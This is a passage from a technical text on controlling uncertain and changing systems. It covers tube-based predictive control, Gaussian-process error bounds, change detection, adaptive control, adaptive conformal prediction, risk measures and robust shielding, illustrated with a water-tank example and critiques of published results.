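*Tube-based predictive control* applies the same caution to limits on the state. Like a predictive safety filter, a tube controller replans at every step. It plans with the nominal model and adds feedback that pulls the real state back towards the plan. If disturbances have a known maximum, the real state stays within a fixed distance of the plan, and this region around the plan is the *tube*. The planner then tightens every limit by the width of the tube.

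Suppose disturbances change the tank's level by at most 0.15 m per step, and the feedback removes half of any deviation from the planned level at each step. The deviation e then follows e' = 0.5e + w, where w is the disturbance, so if it starts at zero it cannot exceed 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 m. To keep the actual level within 0.4 m of its target, the planned level must stay within 0.1 m of it. The planner must also reserve part of the valve's range for the feedback, which may need to change the level by up to 0.15 m in one step.

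An engineer can allow for model error by adding it to the disturbance. If the model's prediction of the next level may be off by another 0.05 m, the tube widens to 0.4 m, and the controller can only aim for the target.

The tube is valid only if the disturbance bound and the feedback model are right. With the one-step delay, disturbances of 0.15 m can push the level 0.5 m from the plan, which is beyond the limit even if the plan stays at the target. The engineer would have to reduce the disturbances to 0.12 m or change the feedback. With the same delay and a feedback gain of 1, no finite tube exists.

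### Error bounds from Gaussian processes

A tube needs a number for the largest model error, and engineers often use *Gaussian-process regression* to get one from data. It estimates an unknown function f, such as the difference between the nominal and true dynamics, and gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every point. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows further away. Under certain assumptions,

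|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

holds at every point at once with a stated probability, so μ(x) + βσ(x) and μ(x) − βσ(x) can serve as the limits of an uncertainty set.

β is hard to choose. It depends on the noise and on an upper bound B for the function's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm*, which measures the function's size and complexity. The kernel determines how similar the function's values should be at nearby points. For a kernel scaled to a maximum of 1, a single bump with the kernel's shape and a height of 3 has a norm of 3, while a function that wiggles rapidly has a far larger one. Without measurement noise, β = B is enough. A user who sets B = 2 for a function with a norm of 5 may therefore get a band that is much too narrow.

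*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) explains why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, a function could take any value between measurements, so nobody could calculate how far it strays there. Assuming a known B makes the calculation possible.

But engineers have no good way to find B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines methods that tune a controller on a real machine while trying only settings that the bound certifies as safe. As far as Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe know, every earlier implementation of the popular SafeOpt family of algorithms replaced the theoretical β with a convenient value, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. Their experiments show that this replacement can cause significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign cases. An incorrect B also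 causes violations, even when the formula for β is valid. The full study, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit.

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on a *Lipschitz bound* instead, a limit on how steeply the function can change. Suppose a setting has a measured score of 5, measurement noise is at most 1, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of the setting. If a score of 0 or more is safe, every setting within (5 − 1)/2 = 2 units is safe too. The Gaussian process is then used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor choice of β slows the search without making it unsafe. The Lipschitz bound is still an assumption, but an engineer can sometimes derive it from physics or a detailed simulation.

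Other researchers try to estimate B. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) does this from noise-free samples. The method calculates the norm of the simplest function that passes through the samples. The true norm may be higher, so the method estimates the difference from how quickly the approximation improves as samples are added. This suits cases such as replacing a slow predictive controller with a fast learned copy, where the engineer can query the original safely and exactly. It doesn't help with noisy measurements from a real machine. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes bounding the norm as a largely unsolved problem.

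A valid bound can also be too wide to be useful. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three bounds in a safe controller for a small simulated system with an unknown oscillating term. The controller had the lowest success rate with an older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, so the choice of bound affects the controller's performance as well as the guarantees its designer can prove.

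### Randomised simulators and ensembles

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of a simulator that differ in properties such as mass, friction and delay. It usually maximises the average return over these versions, whereas robust planning maximises the worst-case return.

In the tank example, the best gain depends heavily on what the engineer randomises. Suppose training minimises the average variance of the level. If the simulator varies only the strength of the noise, the best gain is still 1. If it makes the valve 20% stronger in half of the runs and 20% weaker in the rest, the best gain is about 0.97. With the unmodelled delay, a gain of 0.97 gives the level a standard deviation of 0.48 m, which is more than the distance to the limits. The best gain falls to about 0.85 if 1% of the simulations include the delay, and to about 0.54 if half do. An unstable tank has such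 a large variance that even a few cases dominate the average.

Qian and colleagues tested domain randomisation with a standard deep Q-learning algorithm in two small simulated tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. A random action replaced the learner's choice 10% of the time during training and never during deployment. Domain randomisation reduced the gap between training and deployment in both tasks, especially in Cliff Walking. In a separate test, the gap grew as the share of random actions in training rose to 70%.

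They also tested regularisation, which discourages large weights in the network. At its best setting it reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 206.7 to 150.1 in Cliff Walking. The evidence is weaker than Qian and colleagues suggest when they describe the results as in full agreement with their theory. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.9 for the unregularised learner in Taxi. In Cliff Walking, a setting ten times weaker than the best one gave a gap of 204.5, almost no improvement, while one 10,000 times weaker gave 162.7. Their theorem also does not imply that randomisation helps in general, because the extrinsic bound depends on the distance between the training and deployment environments, which randomising the simulator can increase or reduce.

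An *ensemble* is a group of models trained on the same task, and disagreement between them is a rough sign of too little data. Foffano's method trains three neural networks and lets an adversary choose, at each simulated step, the network whose prediction is worst for the policy. The ensemble serves as an (s, a)-rectangular uncertainty set. Foffano reports that in tests on three small standard tasks, Frozen Lake, Cartpole and Pendulum, the resulting policies were more robust to model errors than policies that treated the learned dynamics as correct.

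Three networks can make similar predictions that are all wrong. If none of them receives the previous command as an input, none can represent the valve's delay, and with enough data they will converge on nearly the same mistaken prediction. Ensembles are therefore best at detecting a shortage of data. Models with different inputs or structures are more likely to reveal a missing variable.

### The uncertainty set is an assumption too

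The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the uncertainty set. A controller designed for any valve strength between 0.8 and 1.2 has no guarantee if the valve responds with a delay. An engineer who forgot the delay when writing the model may well forget it again when choosing the set. On this view, robust methods replace one assumption with another that only looks more cautious.

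This is correct, but the assumptions aren't equally risky. A set that includes the nominal model and many others is right whenever the nominal model is, and in many other cases. A limit on the size of an error can also cover causes that nobody thought of. In the tank, any cause that produced no more error at each frequency than a one-step delay would pass the same test at k = 0.5.

One reply to the objection is that the engineer can check the set against data not used to choose it. If 300 independent test runs all stay within the predicted error, the engineer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of runs under the same conditions would exceed it. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) takes this approach. It estimates a limit on the RKHS norm, increases it to be cautious, and checks the resulting error bounds empirically. The bounds held in every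 case. Such a check can reveal a bad set, but passing it doesn't show that the set is valid under untested conditions.

Another response is to widen the set, which protects against more errors but reduces performance. Covering a two-step delay with the small-gain test limits the tank's gain to less than 0.5, and the slow machine in the earlier example loses about 13% of its expected value if the best estimates are right. If the set is too wide, there may be no acceptable controller, as with the tube that filled the whole permitted range. Widening the set in the wrong direction also achieves little. For example, allowing for ever greater variation in the valve's strength guards against a delay only indirectly and sacrifices a lot of performance.

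The third response is a fallback controller that takes over when the observed errors leave the set. It should rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller. For example, a gain of 0.1 keeps the tank stable with delays of up to 15 steps, but it corrects disturbances so slowly that the level would be outside its limits about 8% of the time even without a delay. A fallback that closes both the inlet and the outlet would be safer, if the plant can tolerate the interruption. The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover, so the engineer must set the alarm to trigger well before the main controller fails.

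## Controlling a system that changes over time

The uncertainty sets in the last section describe a system that is unknown but fixed. Many systems change while the controller is running, which is called *non-stationarity*. As the system changes, a model that was accurate at installation can become a structural risk.

### Three ways a system can change

A tank's valve may wear a little every day, which is slow drift. Someone may open a second inlet, which is a sudden change. The controller may also cause a change itself, by moving the valve so often that it wears faster.

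People and other machines can also react to a controller. Suppose an engineer recalculates a car's following distance every month from recorded cut-ins. A larger gap attracts more cut-ins, so a gap of g metres leads to a new calculated safe gap of 20 + 0.5g metres. Starting from 30 m, the gap grows to 35 m, then 37.5 m, and approaches 40 m. If drivers react more strongly and the new gap is 20 + 1.1g, it grows to 53 m, then 78 m, and keeps growing. Each calculation is correct for its data, but those data describe how drivers behaved around the previous controller.

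### Why old guarantees lapse

Many statistical guarantees assume that new data resemble the old. *Conformal prediction*, for example, uses a model's past errors to put a band around its next prediction. Suppose an engineer records 99 errors and uses the 90th smallest as the width of the band on each side of the prediction. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of falling inside the band, however bad the model is.

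After the system changes, a new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the earlier errors. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by half, a band that contained 90% of errors before the change contains only about 73% afterward.

### How much old data to use

One remedy is to use only the most recent W readings. Suppose a quantity drifts by δ per step and each reading has noise with standard deviation σ. The average of the last W readings describes the system as it was about W/2 steps ago, so it lags by δW/2. Its random error is σ/√W. The total is roughly

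δW/2 + σ/√W

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives W = (σ/δ)^(2/3). With σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the best window is 100 readings, and the error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A window of 25 gives 0.21 and a window of 400 gives 0.25, so a moderately wrong choice isn't disastrous. Minimising the mean squared error instead gives a best window of 126 readings.

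With the best window, the error is 1.5(σ²δ)^(1/3), which doesn't shrink however long the system runs. Halving it would require the drift δ to be eight times slower or the sensor noise σ to be about a third as large.

Windows handle sudden changes less well. If the quantity jumps by 1, the average of the last 100 readings is still wrong by 0.5 after 50 steps. Discarding the data from before the jump would be better, but the engineer has to know that the jump happened.

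### Variation budgets and regret

Theorists describe the total change in a system with a *variation budget*. Dam's *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* defines one for rewards and one for transition probabilities. Each is the sum over time of the largest change, for any state and action, from one step to the next. A budget of 1 could come from a single large jump or a thousand changes of 0.001.

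Performance is usually measured by *dynamic regret*, the total reward lost compared with a controller that always knows the current system. The window formula suggests how fast this regret must grow. If a budget B is spread evenly over T steps, the drift per step is B/T and the error per step is proportional to (B/T)^(1/3), which adds up to B^(1/3)T^(2/3). Dam cites a proof by Mao and colleagues that no algorithm can improve on this rate when the drift has no known structure. The regret per step can approach zero if B stays fixed as T grows, but not if the system keeps drifting at the same speed.

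*A Kernel-Based Approach to Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret bound for changing systems with continuous states. Its algorithm, KeRNS, weights each past observation by its age and by how similar its state and action are to the current ones. A sliding window is the special case where the weight drops to zero beyond a certain age. The bound grows with the total variation and with the dimension of the state–action space. The paper also points out that a learner that does nothing about outdated data can have regret proportional to T, so its average regret per step does not shrink over time.

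Dam's algorithm, SVUCRL, is designed to use structure in the drift. Rain, for example, makes a car slip in thousands of states at once, so a learner that detects the slipping in a few states could update the rest. Dam assumes that a small number K of such factors explain most changes in the transitions, apart from occasional local shocks, and claims that regret grows with √T. For a million steps and a budget of 1, regret would be on the order of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

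The claim needs checking before anyone relies on it. The bound also includes the variation budgets multiplied by the longest interval between policy updates, so it grows like √T only if that product is small. Updating more often would shrink the product, but the bound would then fall below the general minimum. The assumption about structure doesn't explain this, because it doesn't restrict how rewards change. The algorithm as printed also averages rewards over the whole history, a practice Domingues and colleagues warn about. The work is purely theoretical, so it includes no experiment that tests the claim.

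#### What low regret leaves out

A controller can have low regret and still fail seriously, just as it can while meeting a limit on average cost. If each crash has a cost of 100, a controller with a regret of 10,000 over a million steps may have crashed a hundred times or not at all, and all hundred crashes could have followed a single change in the system.

Both algorithms also explore optimistically. SVUCRL plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data, and considers a wider range of models where the system seems to be changing. Widening this range makes an optimistic learner more willing to try things, whereas it would make a robust planner more cautious. Optimism can help the learner discover that a blocked route has reopened, but it is dangerous if it leads the learner to test a worn brake by relying on it.

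### Detecting a change

A common detector is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954. Let e be the difference between the actual and predicted level of the tank, and σ its normal standard deviation. At each step the detector updates

S ← max(0, S + e/σ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. While the model is right, the 0.5 pulls S back towards zero. If the average error rises by σ, S climbs by about 0.5 per step. A second sum watches for downward shifts.

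The threshold balances false alarms against delay. For normally distributed, independent errors, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold | Steps between false alarms | Delay after a shift of σ | Delay after a shift of 0.25σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 8 | 74 |
| 5 | 470 | 10 | 140 |
| 8 | 9,600 | 16 | 740 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. It only doubles the delay for the larger shift, but increases it tenfold for the smaller one.

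Suppose the tank has a gain of k = 0.5 and no valve delay, and the inflow suddenly adds 0.1 m per step, which is one standard deviation. The level settles 0.2 m above its target and is then outside its limits about 4% of the time, up from 0.05%. During the 16 steps before the alarm, the level is outside its limits for less than one step on average. That may be acceptable for water but not for a toxic liquid.

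A detector responds reliably only to the kind of change it was built for. If the valve develops a one-step delay, a detector that monitors only the average prediction error will miss it, because the average stays at zero while the error's spread and its relation to earlier commands change. Slow drift can also go undetected if the engineer keeps refitting the model, because each new model absorbs a little of the drift and the errors always look normal. The engineer can avoid this by also comparing the system with a fixed model from the day of installation.

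### Adaptive control

*Adaptive control* adjusts the controller's parameters continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. In a typical design, a reference model describes how the machine should respond to commands, and the error e is the difference between its output and the machine's. Each parameter k then changes at the rate

dk/dt = Γ·w·e

where w is a measured signal that the parameter multiplies and Γ sets the speed of adaptation. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several such schemes were stable. The proofs assumed, among other things, that the designer knew a property of the machine called its relative degree. For controllers that act in discrete steps, this amounts to knowing the delay exactly.

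Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can happen when the assumption is false. Suppose w contains an oscillation c·sin(ωt) and e contains one of the same frequency, a·sin(ωt + φ). Their product has a constant part, ½ac·cos φ. Adaptation integrates the product, so the parameter moves steadily in one direction:

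k(t) ≈ k(0) + ½Γac·cos φ·t

With a = 0.1 and c, Γ and cos φ all equal to 1, it moves by 5 in 100 seconds and keeps moving for as long as the oscillations last.

The parameter can grow if the operator's commands contain a frequency at which the machine can't match the reference model, or if a persistent disturbance enters the measured output and so appears in both w and e. The disturbance can have any frequency, and even a constant offset is enough. As the parameter grows, the loop gain rises until it excites the fast dynamics that the model left out, and the system becomes unstable. With a fixed linear controller, such a disturbance can't affect stability.

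The tank with the slow valve shows a simpler version. Suppose the gain starts at 0.5 and an adaptive rule adds 0.01x² to it at every step, where x is the deviation from the target. Without noise, a single deviation of 0.3 m dies away and raises the gain by only about 0.002. With the usual noise, the deviations continue, so the gain keeps rising and reaches 1 after about 1,300 steps. At one step per minute, the tank works for most of a day before it becomes unstable.

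Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) predicted in an earlier report with the same title that physical systems controlled by these algorithms would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, they say only that instability is likely. They also discuss a possible remedy, varying the commands enough for the parameters to settle at the right values. They warn that this is not a complete solution, because the commands must vary mostly at low frequencies and the method may tolerate only extremely small model errors.

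#### Later repairs

Engineers have since modified the adaptation rule in several ways. A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise. *Leakage* constantly pulls each parameter back towards a default value. *Projection* keeps the parameters within fixed limits. In the tank, a limit of 0.6 on the gain would prevent the instability, but choosing that limit requires some idea of how slow the valve might be.

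Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps a system with one state variable bounded under any commands, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. They describe most earlier repairs as qualitative or valid only locally. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues also use projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

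General results are still limited. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) proves strong robustness for a special class of systems and leaves open how far such guarantees extend beyond that class. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers a broader class, provided that the unmodelled part is below a threshold proportional to the size of the signals. It also notes that a larger neural network may leave less of the system unmodelled but can also lower the threshold, so it isn't necessarily safer.

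"Bounded" in these theorems means that the state stays within some finite limit, which may not be a safe one. For example, a tank can overflow even if its level stays within 3 m of the target.

### Prediction bands that adjust themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapt the width of a conformal band instead of the controller. Let α be the intended miss rate, such as 10%, and let err be 1 if the last outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise. The method builds each band for a working miss rate α(t), which it updates by

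α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

With the chosen step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next band. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Whatever the data, even if an adversary chose them, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

With a starting value of 10%, this is 181/T, so the miss rate is at most about 28% over the first 1,000 steps and 12% over the first 10,000.

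Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show four in detail, chosen because a fixed method clearly failed on them. The fixed method's coverage moved far from 90%, for example for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year periods. They report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks.

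The guarantee is weaker for control than it looks because it covers the average miss rate and not any particular step, so the misses may all come together after a change. Starting from a working rate of 10%, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the rate falls below zero. The band then becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, which is why the guarantee holds for any data. But a controller that has to stay safe for every outcome in an infinite band has no action it can take. After a long run of hits, the method may make the bands too narrow, which brings the miss rate back up. A larger γ makes the method react faster but also makes the width fluctuate more.

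Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. In a million steps, a perfectly calibrated 90% band would miss about 100,000 times, give or take 300. The method above guarantees a total within 181 of 100,000, so it sometimes has to issue a worse band to keep the count on target. Suppose a rule lets the average miss rate deviate from its target over T steps by an amount proportional to T^(−β). If β is at most ½, an algorithm can obey the rule on any data and still match ordinary conformal prediction's rate of error when the system isn't changing. It uses the ordinary band and overrides it only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted range. If β is larger, the bands at individual steps have to be less accurate.

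Other methods are designed to shorten the bad period after a change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over short intervals and adapts to how fast the data are shifting. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors used to build the band, and keeps the long-run guarantee.

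### Safe learning in changing simulations

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested how learners cope with sudden changes. A simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" had to run without exceeding a speed limit while losing or regaining legs every million steps. A robot arm had to switch between three household tasks without tipping over a mug.

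The table compares four algorithms. PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores safety, CPO and CPPO-PID are constrained learners, and Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier conditions. Each cell gives the reward (for the arm, the success rate) and then the total safety cost.

| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
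| PPO | 2,079; 7,368 | 3,282; 9,181 | 89%; 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536; 496 | 2,709; 886 | 85%; 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488; 577 | 2,689; 801 | 1%; 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631; 393 | 2,690; 312 | 14%; 25,014 |

Safe EWC's advantage is clear for the ant. For the cheetah, its cost has a standard deviation of 452 across tasks and five seeds, so the difference from CPO could be due to chance. None of the methods solved the arm tasks both reliably and safely.

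In the running tasks, violations rose after each change for every method, even though the speed limit stayed the same. CPO's violations also jumped when the arm returned to a task it had already learned, which suggests that CPO had forgotten how to do that task safely. The experiments probably understate the problem, because Coursey and colleagues told the learners when each change occurred, whereas a real machine would first have to detect it.

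They also tried moving the safety penalty from the reward to the training loss, and reported results identical to the last digit to those of the same algorithm with no penalty. They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it probably had no effect at all because, like the CVaR penalty of Enwerem and colleagues, it depended only on recorded costs.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method that adjusts safety limits, such as the required gap to the car in front, using forecasts of traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise. In a simulated motorway merge under strong changes, an unconstrained learner averaged 165.1 violations, one with fixed limits averaged 4.76, and LILAC+ averaged 1.55. Their rewards were 177.6, 119.5 and 109.7 respectively.

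Most of the improvement came from having any limits at all. Adapting them removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations but reduced reward by 8%. Clearance was slightly greater overall with the fixed limits, so LILAC+ wasn't simply more cautious everywhere. However, its detector got the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and Tomashevskiy tested only this one driving task.

### A working procedure

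Before deployment, the engineer should compare how long the machine takes to leave its limits after the worst plausible change with how long detection and handover take. With k = 1, a delay in the tank's valve raises the standard deviation of the level to 0.4 m within 24 steps. A detector that needs 16 steps leaves at most 8 of those steps for handover. If handover would come too late, the protection must be permanent, such as a lower gain.

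The engineer should first monitor prediction errors, including their average, spread and relation to earlier commands. The engineer should also track how close the system comes to its limits, how often a safety filter intervenes, the values of any adaptive parameters, and conditions that might explain a change, such as temperature and valve travel.

**When to widen margins.** Widening margins has little downside and is easy to reverse, so a low alarm threshold is suitable. In the tank example, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every three hours, which is acceptable if the response is only to slow the inflow briefly. Margins should also grow with the age of the data. In the window example, an up-to-date estimate needs a margin of about 0.25, which covers the lag of 0.05 plus two standard deviations of noise. After 200 steps without an update, the estimate needs another 0.2.

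Tomashevskiy's method uses another trigger. It tightens the limits if the forecast change is faster than the controller can adapt. It estimates how fast the controller can adapt from the largest recent change that the system handled without using its fallback.

Handing over to a fallback usually interrupts the work, so it needs a higher alarm threshold. In the tank, a threshold of 8 gives a false alarm about once a week. The controller should also hand over whenever no available action satisfies the widened margins, even without an alarm.

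Relearning should wait until there are enough data from after the change. If σ = 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 readings. The engineer may need to vary the commands within safe limits to get informative data, and should test the new controller on data not used to train it before using it. The old controller is worth keeping in case the old conditions return. If the alarm sounds again soon after every update, the controller may be causing the change itself. Making smaller updates and measuring after each one would then show how the system responds.

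## Treating several kinds of risk in one controller

Most methods described so far act mainly on one kind of risk, but a working controller usually faces all three. Some combinations take little extra work, because several risk measures used for statistical risk are also worst cases over a set of models, so they protect against some model errors too. They don't cover errors like the slow valve, however, so a design also needs parts that deal with those directly.

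### Risk aversion as a worst case

Suppose an adversary may change the model's probabilities, but may not make any event more than ten times as likely. The lowest expected return that the adversary can produce is exactly the CVaR of the worst 10% of runs. In general, if P is the nominal model and α the fraction of runs,

CVaR = min over Q of E_Q[R], where Q(event) ≤ P(event)/α for every event

The earlier gamble returns 12 in 95% of runs and −20 in the other 5%. With α = 10%, the adversary can raise the probability of −20 from 0.05 to 0.5. The expected return is then 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −4, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. The two calculations agree because averaging over the worst tenth of runs gives each of those runs ten times its usual weight and ignores the rest.

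The entropic measure has no hard limit on the changes but charges for them:

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + D(Q, P)/β }

D is the *relative entropy*, the average of ln(Q/P) under the new probabilities, which is zero if nothing has changed. For the gamble with β = 0.1, the adversary does best by raising the probability of −20 to 56%. This lowers the expected return to −6.0 but adds a charge of 10.3, for a total of about 4.2, the same as the earlier score. A larger β reduces the charge for a given change, so the measure is more cautious. EVaR replaces the charge with a limit of ln(1/α) on the relative entropy. At α = 10%, the limit is 2.3, which lets the adversary raise the probability of −20 to 88%.

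A controller chosen for its CVaR is therefore protected against moderate errors in the probabilities. If the gamble fails in 20% of runs instead of the assumed 5%, its expected return is 5.6, well above the CVaR of −4. The expected return is at least the CVaR under every model within the factor of ten.

### Where the equivalence ends

CVaR scales the probabilities in the model, so an event the model gives zero probability stays impossible at every CVaR level. Any model that includes the event also has infinite relative entropy with respect to the original. Suppose the machine behind the gamble has a third outcome, a fire that costs 2,000, and the engineer left it out of the model. The calculated CVaR remains −4 however likely the fire is.

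The tank with the slow valve illustrates this for omitted dynamics. Let the cost be the sum of the squared deviations from the target. In the nominal model, the valve responds at once and the noise is normal, so the total cost is less likely to exceed any given amount with a gain of k = 1 than with any other gain. Every risk measure that assigns lower risk to lower costs is therefore minimized at k = 1, however risk-averse it is, even though a one-step delay makes the system unstable at that gain.

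In this model, normal noise can by chance move the level as a late valve would, so the delay isn't strictly impossible. With k = 0.5, imitating the delay adds about 0.2 to the relative entropy at every step. EVaR for the worst 10% of runs allows a total relative entropy of 2.3, so it protects against the delay for only about 12 steps.

The remedy is to include the delay in the model. If the engineer gives it a probability of 1%, CVaR over the worst 10% of runs can weight it as if its probability were up to 10%. The engineer still has to think of the delay first, or use a set of models that covers outcomes the nominal model excludes.

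### One layer or two

Risk aversion already provides some robustness. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) acknowledge the equivalence between risk aversion and robustness but argue for modelling them in two layers. An inner risk measure handles the randomness of costs when the transition probabilities are known, and an outer one handles uncertainty about those probabilities.

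Han and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. One approach is to mix all the candidate distributions and take the average income of the poorest 5% of the mixture. The other is to find the average income of the poorest 5% under each candidate, then average over the worst half of the candidates. Han and colleagues prefer the second because it protects the poor even if the policymaker's beliefs are badly wrong.

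The same difference appears in the gamble. Suppose the machine fails in either 1% or 9% of runs, and the engineer considers both equally likely. Mixing them gives a failure rate of 5% and a CVaR of −4, as if the rate were known. With two layers, the CVaR is 8.8 if the rate is 1% and −16.8 if it is 9%, so the score over the worst half of the candidates is −16.8. Unlike the mixture, the two-layer score shows that testing the machine would be worthwhile.

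Another argument for separate layers is that a single risk measure inflates every probability by the same factor, including those the engineer knows well. In the earlier example of the machine that can run fast or slowly, the uncertainty set allowed the breakdown probability to rise from 0.2% to 1% at high speed but only from 0.1% to 0.2% at low speed. CVaR at 20%, applied at every step, would also raise the probability to 1% at high speed, but it would raise it to 0.5% at low speed. The worst-case value of running slowly would then fall from 66.8 to 53.5, even though the uncertainty set excludes breakdown probabilities above 0.2% at that speed.

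There is also a good case for treating the risks together. Two coherent layers, one inside the other, together form another coherent risk measure. In the gamble, the two layers let the adversary raise the probability of "bad machine and failure" twentyfold, from 4.5% to 90%. An engineer who picks a cautious level for each layer may not realise that the layers' factors multiply.

The mixture also describes the risk reasonably well for an operator who runs the machine only once, because the chance of losing 20 is 5% whatever its source. Over a thousand runs the source matters, because a machine with a high failure rate keeps that rate on every run. A single measure can capture this if the engineer applies it to the total return over all the runs, so much of the apparent need for a second layer comes from scoring one run at a time. In the worst half of cases, the average return per run is about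 10.2 if the failure rate is known to be 5%, and about 9.1 if it could be either 1% or 9%.

Two layers are more useful during design, because they separate the risk that more tests would reduce from the risk that would remain. A single measure over the whole period of use is better for deciding whether to accept the finished controller. Han and colleagues' algorithm updates its probabilities as data arrive, so the outer layer matters less over time. However, it applies both layers again at every step, which treats a fixed unknown as if it could take a new unfavourable value each time, as a rectangular uncertainty set does.

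### Guarantees from estimated probabilities

A shield normally needs a model of the possible outcomes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that limits the probability of violating a logical specification when the transition probabilities are only estimates. It therefore covers a categorical risk (violating the specification), randomness in the system, and one source of model error (inaccurate transition probabilities).

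The program first samples every action in every state and computes a confidence interval for each transition probability. For each state, it then calculates the lowest probability of a violation that a policy can guarantee under the worst transition probabilities in those intervals. While the system runs, the shield keeps a *violation budget*, the highest probability of a violation allowed for the rest of the run. It allows an action only if the worst-case average of the next states' budgets is no more than the current budget.

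Suppose a robot has a budget of 5% for the probability of a violation and can take a shortcut. The shortcut may lead onto ice, where even the best policy fails half the time, or onto dry floor, where the robot can avoid any violation. Based on the samples, the probability of ice is between 2% and 6%. In the worst case, the ice uses 0.06 × 50% = 3 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 2 points give the robot a budget of 2/0.94 ≈ 2.1% for later risks if it reaches the dry floor. A shield that relied on a point estimate of 4% would allow 3.1% there. If the true probability of ice was 6% and the robot used its whole budget, the overall probability of a violation would be 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% budget.

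Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the specification if the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also prove that the shield allows every safe policy of the uncertain model if its calculated risks are exact and some further conditions hold.

Such a controller needs a lot of data. With 1,000 transitions to estimate and an overall confidence of 95%, a transition that never occurred in 100 samples could still have a probability of 10%. After 10,000 samples, the upper limit on its probability is about 0.1%. As with the earlier guarantees for LTL, an engineer who doesn't know which transitions exist has to assume a minimum probability for each. If that minimum is 1%, about 1,050 samples with the same outcome are enough to rule out any other outcome at this confidence.

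In tests on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required safety probability whenever they could be built. Shields based on point estimates often fell short when samples were few, although they frequently earned high rewards. For one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed. The proof is stronger evidence than the tests, because each safety estimate used only 15 episodes, and a policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a failure. The samples also came from a simulator. If the simulator leaves out a delay present in the real system, the intervals will converge on the wrong probabilities.

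### Checking the model while the machine runs

A controller can also start with an uncertain model and check for signs that the model is wrong. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) combines Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with such a check. A Gaussian process estimates the unmodelled force on the machine in each state, with a range such as a 95% interval. The reachability calculation then finds the safe set for that range, and a safe controller takes over from the learned policy at the set's boundary.

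The safety value V is the smallest future margin to a forbidden state, and a contour of V is a set of states with the same value. If the range is correct along any one contour between the machine and the danger, the safe controller can stop the machine from crossing it, even if the range is wrong elsewhere. The safe controller therefore also takes over when new measurements make the range doubtful, including when the machine is far from the boundary.

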